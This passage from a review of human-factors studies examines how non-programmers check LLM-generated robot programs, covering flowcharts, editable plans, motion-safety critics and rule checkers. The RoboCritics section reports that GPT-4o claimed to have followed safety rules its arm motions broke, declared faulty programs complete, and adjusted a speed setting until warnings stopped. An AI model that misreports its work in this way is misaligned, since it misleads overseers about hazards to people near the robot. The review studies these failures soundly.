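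The participants' wording does not explain all the unsafe cases. One participant described a fire being lit in the fireplace at night, and the model produced an evacuation procedure, although a reader could tell from the rule that the house was not on fire. In two of the other unsafe cases, the video had shown a door opening for a dog in a smoky room, so the intended behaviour did include opening a door, but not every door and window.

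Several of these results do not transfer to robot programming. The participants never saw the code, so the study did not test whether they would have noticed the errors or how they would have repaired them. The model could not ask questions, and nobody ran the code on real devices. Smart-home actions such as opening a window are also simpler than those of a robot arm, which can take the right object to the right place but along a dangerous path. The 34% reflects these videos, these participants and one model's response to very brief rules, so it is not a reliable error rate for robots.

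The way the errors arose is more likely to transfer. When a person states only part of what they want, the model has to fill in the rest, and the result can look complete. Cocobo's list of needs gives people a chance to catch this before any code is written. They would probably have noticed the problem of the locked bathroom door if the list had included the lock. Andrao and colleagues recommend plain-language summaries or a visual simulation, with extra confirmation for actions that could hurt someone, but they did not test these remedies.

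### Do fewer requests mean better checking?

Woods and Seifi reasonably count fewer requests as less effort for the user. But a participant may send fewer requests because the program is right, because each request covers more steps, or because they have stopped looking for faults. In the rearranging task, the full version cut the average number of requests from 5.8 to 1.9 and nearly doubled the number of people who succeeded, which careless acceptance can't explain. In the feeding task, the number of requests also fell, by almost half, but success did not improve. Some participants may have accepted a poor result sooner, or given up because they found corrections too slow. Woods and Seifi do not report whether the people who failed knew they had failed.

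In a study of Python learners that involved no robot, a single request could give a good result with very little checking. *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* (Kazemitabaar, Ericson and colleagues, 2023) analysed the logs of 33 learners aged 10 to 17 who could use Codex. Their programs scored an average of 96% when they got the whole solution from one request and 76% when they built it from several.

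More than half of the requests were copies of an expert-written task description, so the learners avoided the hardest part of Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. They also chose their own approach and may have used a single request mostly for the easier tasks. The 20-point gap therefore does not show that making a single request is the better method.

The logs also show that learners did not run the code after 485 of the 1,666 requests, and in 63 of those cases they submitted it as their final answer. Many of those programs may well have been correct, because most of Codex's output was, but the learners had no evidence of this. In a follow-up exercise, learners had to change a finished program without Codex's help. The average score was 62% when the original had come from a single request and 73% when the learner had written it. This is only a correlation, but someone who can't change a program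 may also have trouble finding a fault in it.

Sending a robot one step at a time lets the user see the result of each movement before asking for the next, and stop if the gripper picks up the wrong cylinder. With a ten-step program, the arm may already be pouring by the time the user notices the mistake. Counting requests doesn't measure this benefit. However, sending single commands takes longer and leaves the user without a tested program to reuse.

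Researchers could measure checking directly by putting known faults into some programs and recording how many participants catch them before accepting a program. They could then compare a system that needs two requests with one that needs six to see whether people who send fewer requests also miss more faults.

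## Do flowcharts and editable plans help people check a program?

People like to see a robot's plan, and they feel more in control when they can edit it. Researchers have not shown that seeing or editing the plan leads people to accept fewer faulty programs. In the most direct test, SHRIMP, Schroder and colleagues had 35 people do the same task with the plan hidden, visible and editable. Participants felt more in control with the editable plan than with the hidden one, but their success at the task did not differ significantly.

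### Cocobo's flowchart

Ge and colleagues tested Cocobo's chat and flowchart on a Temi service robot with 16 people aged 16 to 30 who had little programming experience. The three tasks were to patrol an office after hours and remind anyone still there to leave, give visitors a tour of an exhibition, and guide expected visitors to the right room.

All 16 participants finished the tasks, 10 of them within the 25-minute limit for each task. The System Usability Scale (SUS) score was 72.3, a little above a typical product's. Twelve people found the flowchart intuitive, and some said it showed them the main steps without much reading. Three found it hard to use without basic programming knowledge.

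The study had no comparison condition, so it cannot show whether the flowchart helped anyone find a fault. The quality of the finished programs is also unclear, because participants refined each program until they told the researcher they were satisfied, and Ge and colleagues report no separate count of remaining faults. The third task, for example, asked participants to consider what the robot should do with an unknown visitor. A program that left this out would still work whenever the participant tested it with an expected visitor.

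When a user asks for a change in the chat, Cocobo generates the program again and updates the flowchart to match. One participant had trouble following an update: "I'm not sure where it made changes." A careful user has to reread the whole chart, including the parts already checked. Cocobo also had a more targeted tool, MagicDebug, which lets the user select one or more boxes in the flowchart for the model to explain in the chat and change on request. Only four people used it, and the others saw no particular need for it.

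Another participant was pleased that Cocobo "would add interactive details that I did not consider." Such additions can be useful, but users only know about them if they notice them in the flowchart.

A readable plan can also include something the robot cannot do. Sato and colleagues saw this in Robo-Blocks, the comparison system in which people assemble the program themselves. Four of their 14 participants could not program a task because GPT-4o's hint relied on a function the robot lacked, such as an hourly alarm. One complained that the system suggested "things that weren't options." These participants discovered the problem when they looked for a block that didn't exist. In Cocobo's plain-language boxes, an impossible step could look as sensible as any other until the user tested the program.

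### Drawings on a map

Some of Cocobo's developers then tried showing the plan on a map. In *GenComUI*, Ge, Hu and colleagues (2025) first watched how people take instructions from each other. They gave eight people a printed map and coloured pens, and a researcher playing a manager told them how to patrol a building or receive visitors. All eight drew on the map, using arrows for routes, and six sketched branches, such as what to do if somebody was out.

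GenComUI draws similar arrows, numbers and labels on the Temi robot's screen while the user describes a task aloud. New steps fade in and deleted steps fade out, which should help with the problem the Cocobo participant described. At the end, the robot reads the plan back one step at a time and highlights each step on the map.

GPT-4o draws the map from its own description of the task, and writes the final code from that description once the user has confirmed it. Users can therefore use the map to notice that the model has misunderstood a request, but not to find mistakes it makes later when writing the code.

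Twenty people aged 18 to 60, half of them with no programming experience, tried GenComUI and a voice-only version. The voice-only version showed a robot face on the screen, and participants had the same map on paper. They did one simple and one complex task with each version, in an order that varied from person to person.

| Result | Voice only | Voice and drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who succeeded | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
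| Median time (min:s) | 5:26 | 6:47 |
| Median turns in the conversation | 11 | 11 |
| Median SUS score | 63.75 | 73.75 |

The difference in SUS scores was statistically significant and the difference in time was not. Nineteen of the 20 participants preferred the drawings.

In interviews, some participants described using the drawings to check the program, as intended. One could "quickly recognize when it misunderstood something," and another saw from the map that they had left out some steps. With the voice-only version, one participant said, they only discovered problems when the program ran. Catching mistakes sooner might be expected to save time or turns, but participants did not take less time or fewer turns with the drawings. They may have used the time to add detail instead. The success rate doesn't show whether the drawings helped people catch mistakes, because participants in every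 condition could keep making corrections until they thought the robot had done the task correctly.

The ratings also need caution, because participants who liked GenComUI probably rated it more generously on everything. They rated it as quicker to respond, although the researchers had designed the two versions to have similar response times. They also rated it higher for privacy and security, which drawings on a map do not obviously affect. Ge and colleagues write in their introduction that GenComUI significantly improved efficiency and accuracy in complex tasks, but their reported times and success rates do not show this.

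GenComUI let participants change the drawing only by voice, so three of them wanted to change it by touch. SHRIMP offers this kind of direct editing, but for a list of steps instead of a map.

### SHRIMP's three versions

Schroder and colleagues gave each participant one of three tabletop tasks: setting out a bowl, a cup and a spoon, pouring two cups into a bowl, or clearing two cups and a bowl into a box. Participants used the three versions in counterbalanced order and had up to ten minutes per version to plan the task with GPT-5.1.

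With the hidden plan, participants could only type a request, watch the simulation and type another request. The visible plan added a list of the main steps, showing the arm and object for each. The editable plan was the full system, in which participants could also open, replay, reorder and add steps, and change numbers such as the position where the gripper lets go. All three versions had the simulation, and SHRIMP automatically corrected some bad grasps and likely collisions before anyone saw a plan.

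| Average | Hidden plan | Visible plan | Editable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived control (1 to 5) | 3.15 | – | 3.50 |
| Transparency (1 to 7) | 4.34 | – | 4.77 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | – | 29.92 | 37.86 |
| Revisions | 3.68 | 3.80 | 6.88 |
| Simulation runs | 4.65 | 4.31 | 7.61 |

(A dash marks an average that the paper gives only in a chart.)

The differences shown in control, transparency and workload were statistically significant but fairly small, with effect sizes of about 0.4 for control and workload and 0.3 for transparency. Task success and SUS scores did not differ significantly between the three versions, and all three had below-average SUS scores.

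Schroder and colleagues conclude that seeing the main steps is not enough, and that people need to interact with the full plan. The results only partly support this. Ratings of control and transparency for the visible plan did not differ significantly from those for either the hidden plan or the editable plan. The editable version also added extra detail, a replay and editing all at once, so any of these could explain its higher ratings.

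Participants gave believable reasons for preferring the editable plan. One said it showed where the system's interpretation of the task differed from their own. Another found it much easier to enter a position than to describe it in words. But part of the rise in perceived control may reflect the extra features. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "The system let me do things my own way." A version with more ways to change the plan should score higher on this, even if nobody's final plan is better.

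The extra workload is also hard to interpret. Careful checking may have added to it, since one participant said that wanting to check the robot at each step had slowed them down. But if checking were the main cause, the extra workload should have been clearest in the harder tasks, and it was statistically significant only for clearing the table, the easiest task. One participant in that task thought the editing features were unnecessary because the positions were already correct.

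### A difference that only the numbers show

One of the example plans that Schroder and colleagues print shows how much a list of steps can leave out. The participant asked the robot to empty a cup into the bowl, put the cup back upright in its original position, and do the same with a second cup. The steps for each cup end with `move_to_pose` and `release`, so the two endings look identical in a list.

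The gripper grasps both cups at a height of 1.02, apparently in metres, but releases the first at 1.10 and the second at 1.04. The first cup would therefore fall about 8 cm and the second about 2 cm. With real drinks or glassware, the larger drop could matter.

To find this by reading the plan, a person would need to be able to open the steps and know that the third of the seven numbers in each position is the height. It is probably easier to notice by watching the simulation. The study's success score would not reflect the drop, because it counted only whether the robot poured both cups and moved the first out of the way.

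### Testing a task in parts

Participants used three strategies for writing requests in SHRIMP, and some people used more than one:

- **Stepwise (21 people):** They tested one part of the task at a time and combined the parts at the end. One person asked the robot to move a cup into the box, then the other cup, then the bowl, and finally all three.
- **Cumulative (10 people):** They began with one part and added another to the request at each attempt.
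- **One-shot (28 people):** They described the whole task at once and then changed the details.

Testing a task in parts makes a fault easier to locate. If the robot drops the bowl when asked to move only the bowl, the user knows the problem is with moving the bowl. But when the user combines the parts in a final request, GPT-5.1 writes a new plan, and its movements may differ from those in the plans that worked.

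Six participants in the study reported that similar prompts had produced different plans. Sometimes a prompt much like an earlier successful one led to a different order of steps, which left an arm in a position from which it could not reach the next one. The participants did not know this was the cause, and one was still confused at the end about why the same prompts had worked in the first trial and failed in the other two. A user who has tested every part separately therefore still needs to test the whole plan.

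Changing a number in the plan is a safer way to make a small correction than asking the model for a new plan. It should also be faster, since SHRIMP could take up to 90 seconds to generate a plan. Even so, eight people put details such as distances into new requests. One of them typed "Move the bowl to the left 3 inches" while using the version that let them edit the position. Schroder and colleagues suggest that someone thinking "next to the bowl" may not know which number to change.

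### Why did success not improve?

The SHRIMP tasks may have been too easy for the plan to make much difference, especially clearing the table, where people succeeded more often than when setting it. Setting the table left more room for improvement, but only about a dozen people did each task, too few to detect a modest benefit. In GenComUI, everybody succeeded with both versions, so the success rate could not have shown a benefit.

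The SHRIMP score was also coarse, with one point for each of three subtasks, so a cup 9 cm from the bowl scored the same as a cup 1 cm away. More important for checking, it measured only the result, not what the participant believed. Someone who knew the spoon was in the wrong place but ran out of time got the same score as someone who thought it was right. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) asked participants to judge whether a particular plan would work, but none of the three robot studies did.

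Practice could have hidden a difference as well, despite the counterbalancing. Participants did better in later trials (r = 0.337), and 22 of the 35 said they became more proficient or comfortable. A participant who saw the plan in the first trial could learn which steps the robot needs, and then write a better request when the plan was hidden. Comparing only the first trials would avoid this problem but would leave about 12 people for each version.

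The remaining explanation is that editable plans do little to help people notice faults. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) measured this more directly, though without a robot. In the study, 18 experienced Python users analysed data with three systems based on GPT-4 Turbo. One was an ordinary chat. The other two showed the model's assumptions and planned actions in a form users could edit, and one of these did the analysis one step at a time.

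The researchers chose tasks that all three systems had failed in each of ten trial runs. Each task had two known faults, such as failing to recognise that several sub-brands belonged to the same brand. Participants knew their job was to find mistakes. When they said a result was correct, a researcher checked it and gave a hint if a fault remained.

Participants needed 31 hints in 108 attempts, 13 with the chat and 10 and 8 with the two editable systems. The difference was not statistically significant, but participants felt significantly more in control with both editable systems and rated them as easier to verify and correct. A larger study might confirm a modest benefit from the editable systems. Still, the participants were experienced programmers who had been told to look for mistakes, and they needed eight hints in 36 attempts even with the best of the three systems. One of them "felt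 less need for validation" at the end because they had inspected every step. That is risky when the fault is a missing step, such as putting the cylinder back after pouring.

Editing can also damage a good plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used GPT-3.5-turbo agents for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or exchanging currency, again without a robot. About half the participants could edit the agent's plan before it ran. Three of the six original plans were flawed.

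The average quality of the plans, on a scale from 1 to 5, was slightly lower in the two groups that could edit them (3.6 and 3.7) than without editing (3.8). Editing helped with the currency task, where the original plan had combined two transactions into one step, and raised the average score from 2.0 to 2.3 and 2.4. But all three correct plans got worse on average, and the alarm plan fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. Most people trusted the flawed plans whether or not they could edit them.

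SHRIMP's users were probably less likely to make a plan worse by editing it, because they could watch the effect of an edit in the simulation and go back to an earlier version. The participants in He and colleagues' study edited a written plan before seeing any of it run. Some of their lower scores also came from breaking a rule specific to the study's system, which allowed only one action in each main step. Their misplaced trust in flawed plans is more likely to carry over to robot programs, because a flawed robot plan can look just as plausible as a flawed plan for exchanging currency.

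These results suggest that editable plans help people fix a fault more than they help them notice it. This would explain why participants feel more in control. They can move the cup without having to find the right words, but only once they have noticed that it is in the wrong place.

*Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (Styrud, Iovino and colleagues, 2026) did find that people programmed a simulated robot better with an assistant than without one, and better than the assistant did alone. The 60 participants edited behaviour trees, which are diagrams of actions and conditions that the robot works through repeatedly. The full version of the assistant, which produced these results, combined GPT-4 with a planner and optimisation software that kept looking for a better tree in the background.

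All the participants could see and edit the tree, so the study does not show what they gained from seeing it. They also had help that users of Cocobo and SHRIMP did not. Participants first specified the goal, and the interface then showed a score and whether the assistant's suggested tree achieved that goal. They could therefore tell that a suggestion had failed without spotting the fault themselves.

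## Which faults do people leave in, and do automatic checks help?

Automatic checks on a robot's movement help people produce safer programs, but those programs still contain several hazards. In their study of RoboCritics, Kim and colleagues scored programs from 0 to 10, where 10 means the checks found nothing wrong. Over three tasks, participants' programs averaged 5.0 without the checks and 6.3 with them.

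Styrud and colleagues tested a behaviour-tree assistant that showed people whether a suggestion reached the goal. RoboCritics instead checks how the arm moves along the way, which is harder to judge by eye.

### Five checks on the arm's movement

In RoboCritics, GPT-4o writes each program from a library of commands such as `move_to(x,y,z)` and `open_gripper()`. When the user runs the program, software computes the path of a UR3e arm and records the position of each part of the arm over time. The critics check this record, so they can find hazards that depend on the arm's path. SkillComposer's reviewing model reads only the request and the program.

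Each critic returns "OK", a warning or an error, with an explanation and a hint.

| Critic | What it measures | Warning | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Distance between the gripper and nearby objects | Closer than a set distance | Gripper and object overlap |
| Joint speed | Speed of a point on each part of the arm | Above the recommended speed | Above the robot's maximum |
| Space used | Volume that encloses all the arm's positions | More than half the allowed workspace | Beyond the workspace boundary |
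| Gripper pose | How fast the gripper moves in the direction its fingers point | Above a lower limit | Above a higher limit |
| Pinch points | Gap between parts of the arm | Small enough to be a concern | Small enough to be dangerous |

The gripper-pose critic checks for "spearing", a quick jab with the gripper's fingers in front. A fast sideways movement scores low here, though the speed critic may still flag it. A pinch point is a place where two parts of the arm come close enough to trap a hand.

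The speed check shows how a critic works. The record consists of snapshots of the arm, each with a time in milliseconds. For every pair of neighbouring snapshots, the software goes through these steps:

1. It subtracts the earlier time from the later one and converts the result to seconds.
2. For each part of the arm, it finds where a fixed reference point was in both snapshots.
3. It divides the distance between the two positions by the time.
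4. If the speed is above the robot's maximum, the check ends with an error. If the speed is above only the recommended 1 metre per second, the software notes a warning and carries on.

If the point on the gripper moves 24 mm in 20 milliseconds, its speed is 0.024 / 0.020 = 1.2 metres per second. The user then gets a warning, even if the rest of the movement is slow.

Despite its name, the critic measures how fast parts of the arm travel, which Kim and colleagues use as a stand-in for how fast the joints turn. The two can differ. For example, when the gripper twists on its own axis, the joint may turn quickly while the point being measured hardly moves.

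The collision critic also has limits. It checks only the gripper against the objects, so it would not warn the user that the robot's elbow was about to hit a shelf. It treats each object as an upright box, which includes empty space around round or slanted objects, so it could warn of a collision when nothing would touch. It covers only the objects that the researchers entered in a scene file.

None of the critics checks whether the robot does the task, so a program that moved slowly and with plenty of clearance could get full marks even if it carried an apple to the wrong box.

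### The fix button

For excessive speed, the critic's message includes a suggestion to slow the robot during `move_to` actions and a note that the program may then take longer. Pressing the fix button sends this message to GPT-4o. A stored history of requests, programs and feedback helps the model revise the existing program instead of starting again. The user can read the new code before another run.

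The button spares people from having to describe the problem, which the students in Nguyen and colleagues' study struggled to do. But it can't give GPT-4o commands that the library lacks. When the arm moved too fast, GPT-4o kept changing the number in `reduce_speed` until the warnings stopped, and did not try a different way to move.

### Rules in the prompt compared with checks on the movement

In a test without participants, Kim and colleagues compared their critics with a simpler approach, in which the prompt contained the safety rules and told GPT-4o to revise any code that might break them. In the version with critics, the critics examined the robot's movement after each attempt and sent feedback to GPT-4o. Both versions allowed up to five attempts at each task, but a run ended early if GPT-4o reported that the program was complete and stopped changing it.

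With the rules in the prompt, GPT-4o stopped after 2.3 attempts on average, and its programs averaged 6.3 out of 10. With the critics, it used all five attempts, and its programs averaged 7.7.

GPT-4o often claimed to have followed rules that the arm's movement broke. For example, it said it had used `lib.reduce_speed(25)` to make a program safer, but the motions were still unsafe. An unsafe program can look compliant because whether the speed reduction is enough depends on how far the arm travels and in how much time. The software calculates these only after GPT-4o has written the program.

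The test was very small, with one score for each version and task. Kim and colleagues write that the version with critics did better in all the tasks, but both versions scored 8 in sorting. The version with critics scored higher in recycling (8 against 5) and preparing breakfast (7 against 6). It also made twice as many attempts, so some of the gain may come from extra revision. But in the runs without critics, GPT-4o stopped early because it reported that faulty programs were complete, and an outside check helps prevent this error.

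Neither version handled pinch points well. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the limit of five attempts, the small library and the arm's starting position. The model may be unable to remove a hazard even after it has been detected.

### What participants left in

Kim and colleagues recruited 18 people aged 19 to 68 for the user study through a university mailing list and put nine in each group. After a ten-minute tutorial, participants had ten minutes for each task. In the recycling task, the robot had to throw away several objects without hitting anything. In the sorting task, it had to separate apples by ripeness for making jam. The breakfast task was the hardest because it linked several goals and needed more precise control.

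Both groups could chat with GPT-4o, read the code and replay a simulation, but only one had the critics and the fix button. Kim and colleagues then ran all five critics on both groups' programs.

The table includes the scores from the test without participants, which used the same three tasks.

| Task | People without critics | People with critics | GPT-4o alone, rules in prompt | GPT-4o alone, with critics |
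|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 5.56 | 6.78 | 5 | 8 |
| Sorting | 5.44 | 6.67 | 8 | 8 |
| Preparing breakfast | 3.89 | 5.56 | 6 | 7 |

The critics had a statistically significant benefit in recycling and sorting, with large effect sizes of about 1.2. The difference between groups was largest for breakfast, but it was not significant because individual scores varied so much. With nine people per group, the size of the benefit is uncertain even where it is significant. In recycling, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 2.3 points.

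Each score starts at 10 and loses one point for each critic that gives a warning and two for each that gives an error. A program that scores 5 could have, for example, two errors and a warning, or a warning from each of the five critics, so it must have problems of at least three of the five kinds. A program that scores 7 must have problems of at least two kinds.

The average program in recycling or sorting was therefore far from fault-free in either group. The score may understate the number of faults, because each critic produces one result for the whole run. A program loses the same two points whether it hits one object or four. But one fast downward jab can lose points for both speed and gripper pose.

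Some of these programs may also have been unfinished. A participant who ran out of time with a warning still on the screen gets the same score as one who thought the program was ready, so the scores don't show how many of the remaining hazards people had knowingly accepted.

The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of usability, satisfaction or workload, although the programs from the group without critics had more hazards.

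GPT-4o working alone with the critics scored higher on every task than participants with the critics did on average. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4o had five rounds of feedback and the participants had ten minutes, but it suggests that participants could have got more help from the critics than they did.

### Why a simulation was not enough

Participants without critics could replay the simulated arm as often as time allowed, but their programs still had more hazards. Some hazards are hard to see. A viewer can't easily tell 1.2 metres per second from 0.9, or notice that two parts of the arm have come close enough to trap a finger. A run with these hazards still looks like a success if the apples end up in the right places.

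Even collisions can be hard to judge on a flat screen. Rosen and colleagues (2017) tested this without a language model in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*. They asked 32 novices whether each of 14 planned arm movements would hit blocks on a table, which were arranged so that some hid others from any one viewpoint.

Each participant judged the movements with no picture of the plan, with a picture on an ordinary display, and with a headset that showed the virtual arm in the real room. *ROS2MR* (2026), a later paper on showing robot motion in mixed reality, reports that people were more accurate and faster with the headset than with the display. Participants knew that their job was to look for collisions, whereas someone who is also trying to get breakfast made has less attention for that.

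### Faults that nobody noticed and faults that people tolerated

Kim and colleagues did not record which of the remaining faults participants had noticed. Participants without critics probably missed many of them, and may not have thought of some as faults because they did not see the critics' explanations. For example, a person who has never heard of spearing has little reason to check which way the gripper's fingers point.

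Interviews with the group that had critics show that people left some faults in on purpose. One participant said, "I didn't got bothered by joint speed", and assumed that the robot would normally work behind protective barriers. Whether this tolerated fault was a mistake depends on the workplace. Schoen, White and colleagues (2022) explain in *CoFrame* that factories traditionally put robots in cages or use sensors to detect a person coming too close, while collaborative robots work in the same space as people. The UR3e is a collaborative robot. A speed that is acceptable in a cage could injure somebody at an open bench, and the saved program would not include a record of its author's assumption for the next user.

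Faults could also remain because participants never switched on the relevant critic. They had to select critics before running the program, and they mostly chose collisions, joint speed and space used. One participant said that "the biggest thing I focused on was collisions" because they were the most noticeable problem. This is a reasonable priority, but pinch points and dangerous gripper movements, which can also injure people, received less attention.

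Another participant hardly used the critics, preferring to get the object into the box first and treat safety as fine-tuning at the end. People often work this way, and it makes some sense, since it is pointless to perfect the speed of a movement that the next revision will remove. With only ten minutes, though, they may run out of time before they get to safety.

A similar problem arose in CoFrame, a block-based system for training people to program collaborative robots. CoFrame has no language model, so it serves only as a comparison. In *Improving Human-Robot Collaboration through Abstraction and Scaffolding in Planning and Programming Interfaces*, White (2025) observed 13 novices, mostly engineering students, using it for half an hour. CoFrame ran its checks only when the user pressed a button. One novice saw no errors in the feedback panel and assumed the program had none.

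Some novices wanted the panel to update by itself so that they would not forget it, while others found constant feedback distracting and preferred to finish building first. A simple remedy would be to show "no faults found" and "not checked yet" differently on the screen. Before the user sends a program to the real arm, RoboCritics could similarly list the critics that the user had left off.

A warning also helps little if the person can't tell which part of the program it refers to. CoFrame outlined the faulty block in pink, but one participant had zoomed out to see a long program and could not find the thin outline. "I don't know where specifically these things are happening," the participant told White.

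### Fixes that people accepted without reading

The fix button made it easy to correct a program without understanding the correction. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study admitted to being "kind of lazy" and not analysing the changes. This participant was satisfied if a fix worked and would otherwise press the buttons again.

Only one person is known to have said this, but experienced people also accept code they have not read closely. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people who develop software with AI, though the survey did not involve robots. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it. All but one had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported this less often (correlation −0.53, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Respondents described their own habits, and careful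 readers may differ in other ways, so the survey does not prove that reading prevented the bugs.

A novice using RoboCritics may do better to press the fix button and run the program again than to try to read the Python. The next run shows whether the warning has gone, but the fix may also have changed something else. For example, a revised program could avoid a collision by leaving an object where it was, and still pass all five critics. A user who can't read code therefore needs to watch the whole simulation again after a fix, including the parts that worked before.

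Some fixes got in the way of the task. One participant described a robot that was "stuck trying not to hit the object" when the obvious solution was to move above it. Three participants wanted more control over corrections and often preferred to type their own. One said that with a written request, "I can do what I want to do."

People could also learn something from the fixes, because they could see the revised code and not only a green tick. The participant who preferred writing had looked at the code and had "a little idea" of how to alter the arm's movement by changing a number.

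### How far to trust the scores

The most serious objection to Kim and colleagues' result is that they used the same critics to advise one group and to score both groups' programs. Participants with critics could see part of the marking scheme and press a button to improve their marks. Their scores were therefore likely to rise, which would not necessarily mean that an independent expert would find their programs safer.

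Some of the improvement is probably real. If the computed path takes the gripper through a box, removing that overlap makes the program better regardless of who grades it. But a program that improves only on the space critic's check may be no safer in practice, because using more than half the workspace may be dangerous beside a person and harmless in an empty room.

The score also omits task success, and Kim and colleagues do not report how many programs completed the tasks. An overcautious program could gain points for avoiding an object that it should have picked up. Participants also could not confirm task success on the real arm, because problems with the gripper prevented them from fully observing the robot doing the tasks.

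Kim and colleagues acknowledge that robotics experts did not check the critics' verdicts either. The ideas behind the critics do come from experts, since the critics are adapted from CoFrame, which Schoen and colleagues based on earlier interviews with engineers, installers and trainers who worked with collaborative robots. But an expert's advice to watch for pinch points does not determine how many centimetres should trigger a warning.

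RoboCritics also leaves out some of what those experts worried about. One said that "if I'm moving around steak knives, it's no longer collaborative." CoFrame warns users if the robot carries an unprotected blade. None of the five critics in RoboCritics checks what the robot is holding, so a robot could carry a knife past somebody at a moderate speed without triggering a warning.

In a stronger test, roboticists would judge whether each program was safe and did the task, without knowing which group it came from. The test could also examine whether people miss faults because they can't find them or because they don't try hard enough. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), a study of business users that didn't involve a robot, addressed this by telling participants to distrust the AI and giving them an incentive to do so. People who still miss a fault under those conditions are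 less likely to have been careless.

### Checking a plan against the user's own rules

A robot can move safely and still do the wrong thing. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that compares a plan with rules the user has approved. The study had no robot, so it is included here as a comparison, but some of its plans involve the same kinds of conditions as a robot program, such as finishing one step before starting another.

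In one scenario, a counsellor has to take three relatives from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time. The second relative is in conflict with both of the others and can't be left alone with either, as in the puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. The counsellor has to take the second relative first and later bring that person back to the waiting room temporarily. A plan that starts with anyone else leaves two people in conflict alone together, which is easy to miss when every move in the list looks sensible.

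GPT-4 writes the plan and extracts a list of rules from the user's request. The user ticks the rules that are right, can ask for new versions of the others, and uses sliders to set how strictly each rule applies. A model checker, software that tests each state of the plan against the rules in formal logic, then lists any rules that the plan breaks. GPT-4 revises the plan, for up to three rounds in all.

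Twelve people aged 19 to 48 each worked on two of three scenarios: the counselling problem, cooking for a dinner party and planning a busy week. In each scenario they tried four versions in random order: the full system, one without sliders, one that did not let them correct the rules, and GPT-4 alone.

Participants rated the full version's output higher than the output of GPT-4 alone (p = 0.0013) and of the version without rule correction (p = 0.0011). They were also more satisfied with it than with those two, and found it more useful than all three alternatives. Ease of use did not differ significantly. Lee and colleagues measured opinions and did not count the errors in the plans people accepted, so their study doesn't show whether participants missed fewer errors with the checker.

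The interviews suggest how errors might get through without automatic checks. Eight people found it hard to monitor GPT-4's plans and check them by hand. One said that if they had paid less attention, they might have accepted a wrong answer "because I assume that it's an intelligent machine". Several also realized from the list of rules that their own requests had left out details.

People noticed when the rules were wrong. In the version that did not let them correct the rules, five of the 12 gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misread their requests. Giving up was sensible, since a plan that passes a check against the wrong rules may still be wrong. That people noticed the errors suggests that non-experts can judge a short list of conditions in ordinary language, which is encouraging for systems such as Cocobo that ask people to confirm their needs first.

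### New ways to miss a fault

The sliders in Lee and colleagues' study gave participants a new way to let errors through. A rule set to 100% is compulsory. At lower settings, VeriPlan is less likely to include the rule in a given check, and a plan that breaks the rule can still count as valid, though VeriPlan notifies the user.

Six participants used the sliders hoping to direct GPT-4's attention. They raised the setting for rules that GPT-4 kept breaking and lowered it for rules that it already followed. But lowering a setting also makes the checker less likely to test that rule, so the user is less likely to find out if GPT-4 breaks it in a revision.

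One participant set a rule to 70%, as a kind of negotiation. The rule, that no relative could travel without the counsellor, was a hospital safety requirement in the scenario. The same participant was one of four who said the effect of the sliders was unclear. The puzzle can be solved without relaxing any rule, so for this scenario a simple distinction between "must" and "would like" might have worked better than a percentage.

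A less obvious problem is that the checker tests a formula the user doesn't read. GPT-4 translates the request into formal logic, then translates the formula back into ordinary language for the user to approve. If the formula is wrong but the translation back sounds right, the user has no way to notice.

One of the examples that Lee and colleagues give GPT-4 for this translation shows how it could happen. The sentence is about the activities of an evening after dinner has been cooked: helping with homework, walking the dog and cleaning up. In their notation, where G means "at every point" and F means "at some later point", the formula is:

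G (F cookingDinner ∧ F homeworkAssistance ∧ F dogWalking ∧ F eveningCleanup)

This requires all four activities to happen but does not require dinner to come first, so a plan that put the dog walk before the cooking could pass. That hardly matters for a family evening, but in a robot program the same omission could let the arm pour before it has placed the beaker.

Rules and critics would catch different faults in the earlier pouring program. A rule that the cylinder must end up back in its place could expose the missing return step, which none of the five critics checks for. But that rule would be on the list only if the user had asked for the cylinder to go back, or noticed the omission while reading the list. A collision critic could warn about the flask if the flask was in the scene file.

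## What difference does expertise make?

People who can program tend to repair a generated robot program by editing the code, while others describe the problem and let the model try again. Researchers have not yet shown whether programmers also accept fewer faulty programs, because studies have compared how experts and novices work rather than the faults each group leaves in. In the most detailed comparison, the study of Alchemist, Karli and colleagues gave five life scientists and five robotics students the same task.

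### Ten people and a laboratory recipe

The life scientists were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in biology, chemistry or biophysics. The robotics students were also graduate students, and all participants were between 25 and 29. The task was based on the recipe for LB medium, which laboratories use to grow live cultures. The robot had to pick up several measuring cylinders and pour their contents into one beaker. The containers were plastic and held beads, so a mistake would not break glass or waste chemicals.

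Participants read a manual, watched a video and did a training task with the experimenter's guidance. For the main task, the experimenter went behind a divider and stepped in only after a serious failure or if a participant spent more than 45 minutes on it.

| Result | 5 life scientists | 5 robotics students |
|---|---|---|
| Average total time (min:s) | 63:02 | 61:59 |
| Average programming time | 23:09 | 16:41 |
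| Average debugging time | 13:40 | 6:38 |
| Average time not using the system | 26:13 | 43:27 |
| Average number of errors | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Used the code editor | 1 | 4 |
| Used general functions | 2 | 4 |
| Average SUS score | 56 | 68.5 |

Four of the five life scientists had errors to repair, and all four fixed them by prompting GPT-4 again. The fifth had no errors and said "I lack the confidence to examine the code". Four of the five robotics students edited the code themselves, although one of them had no errors to fix. The fifth student never opened the editor and repaired a program by prompting.

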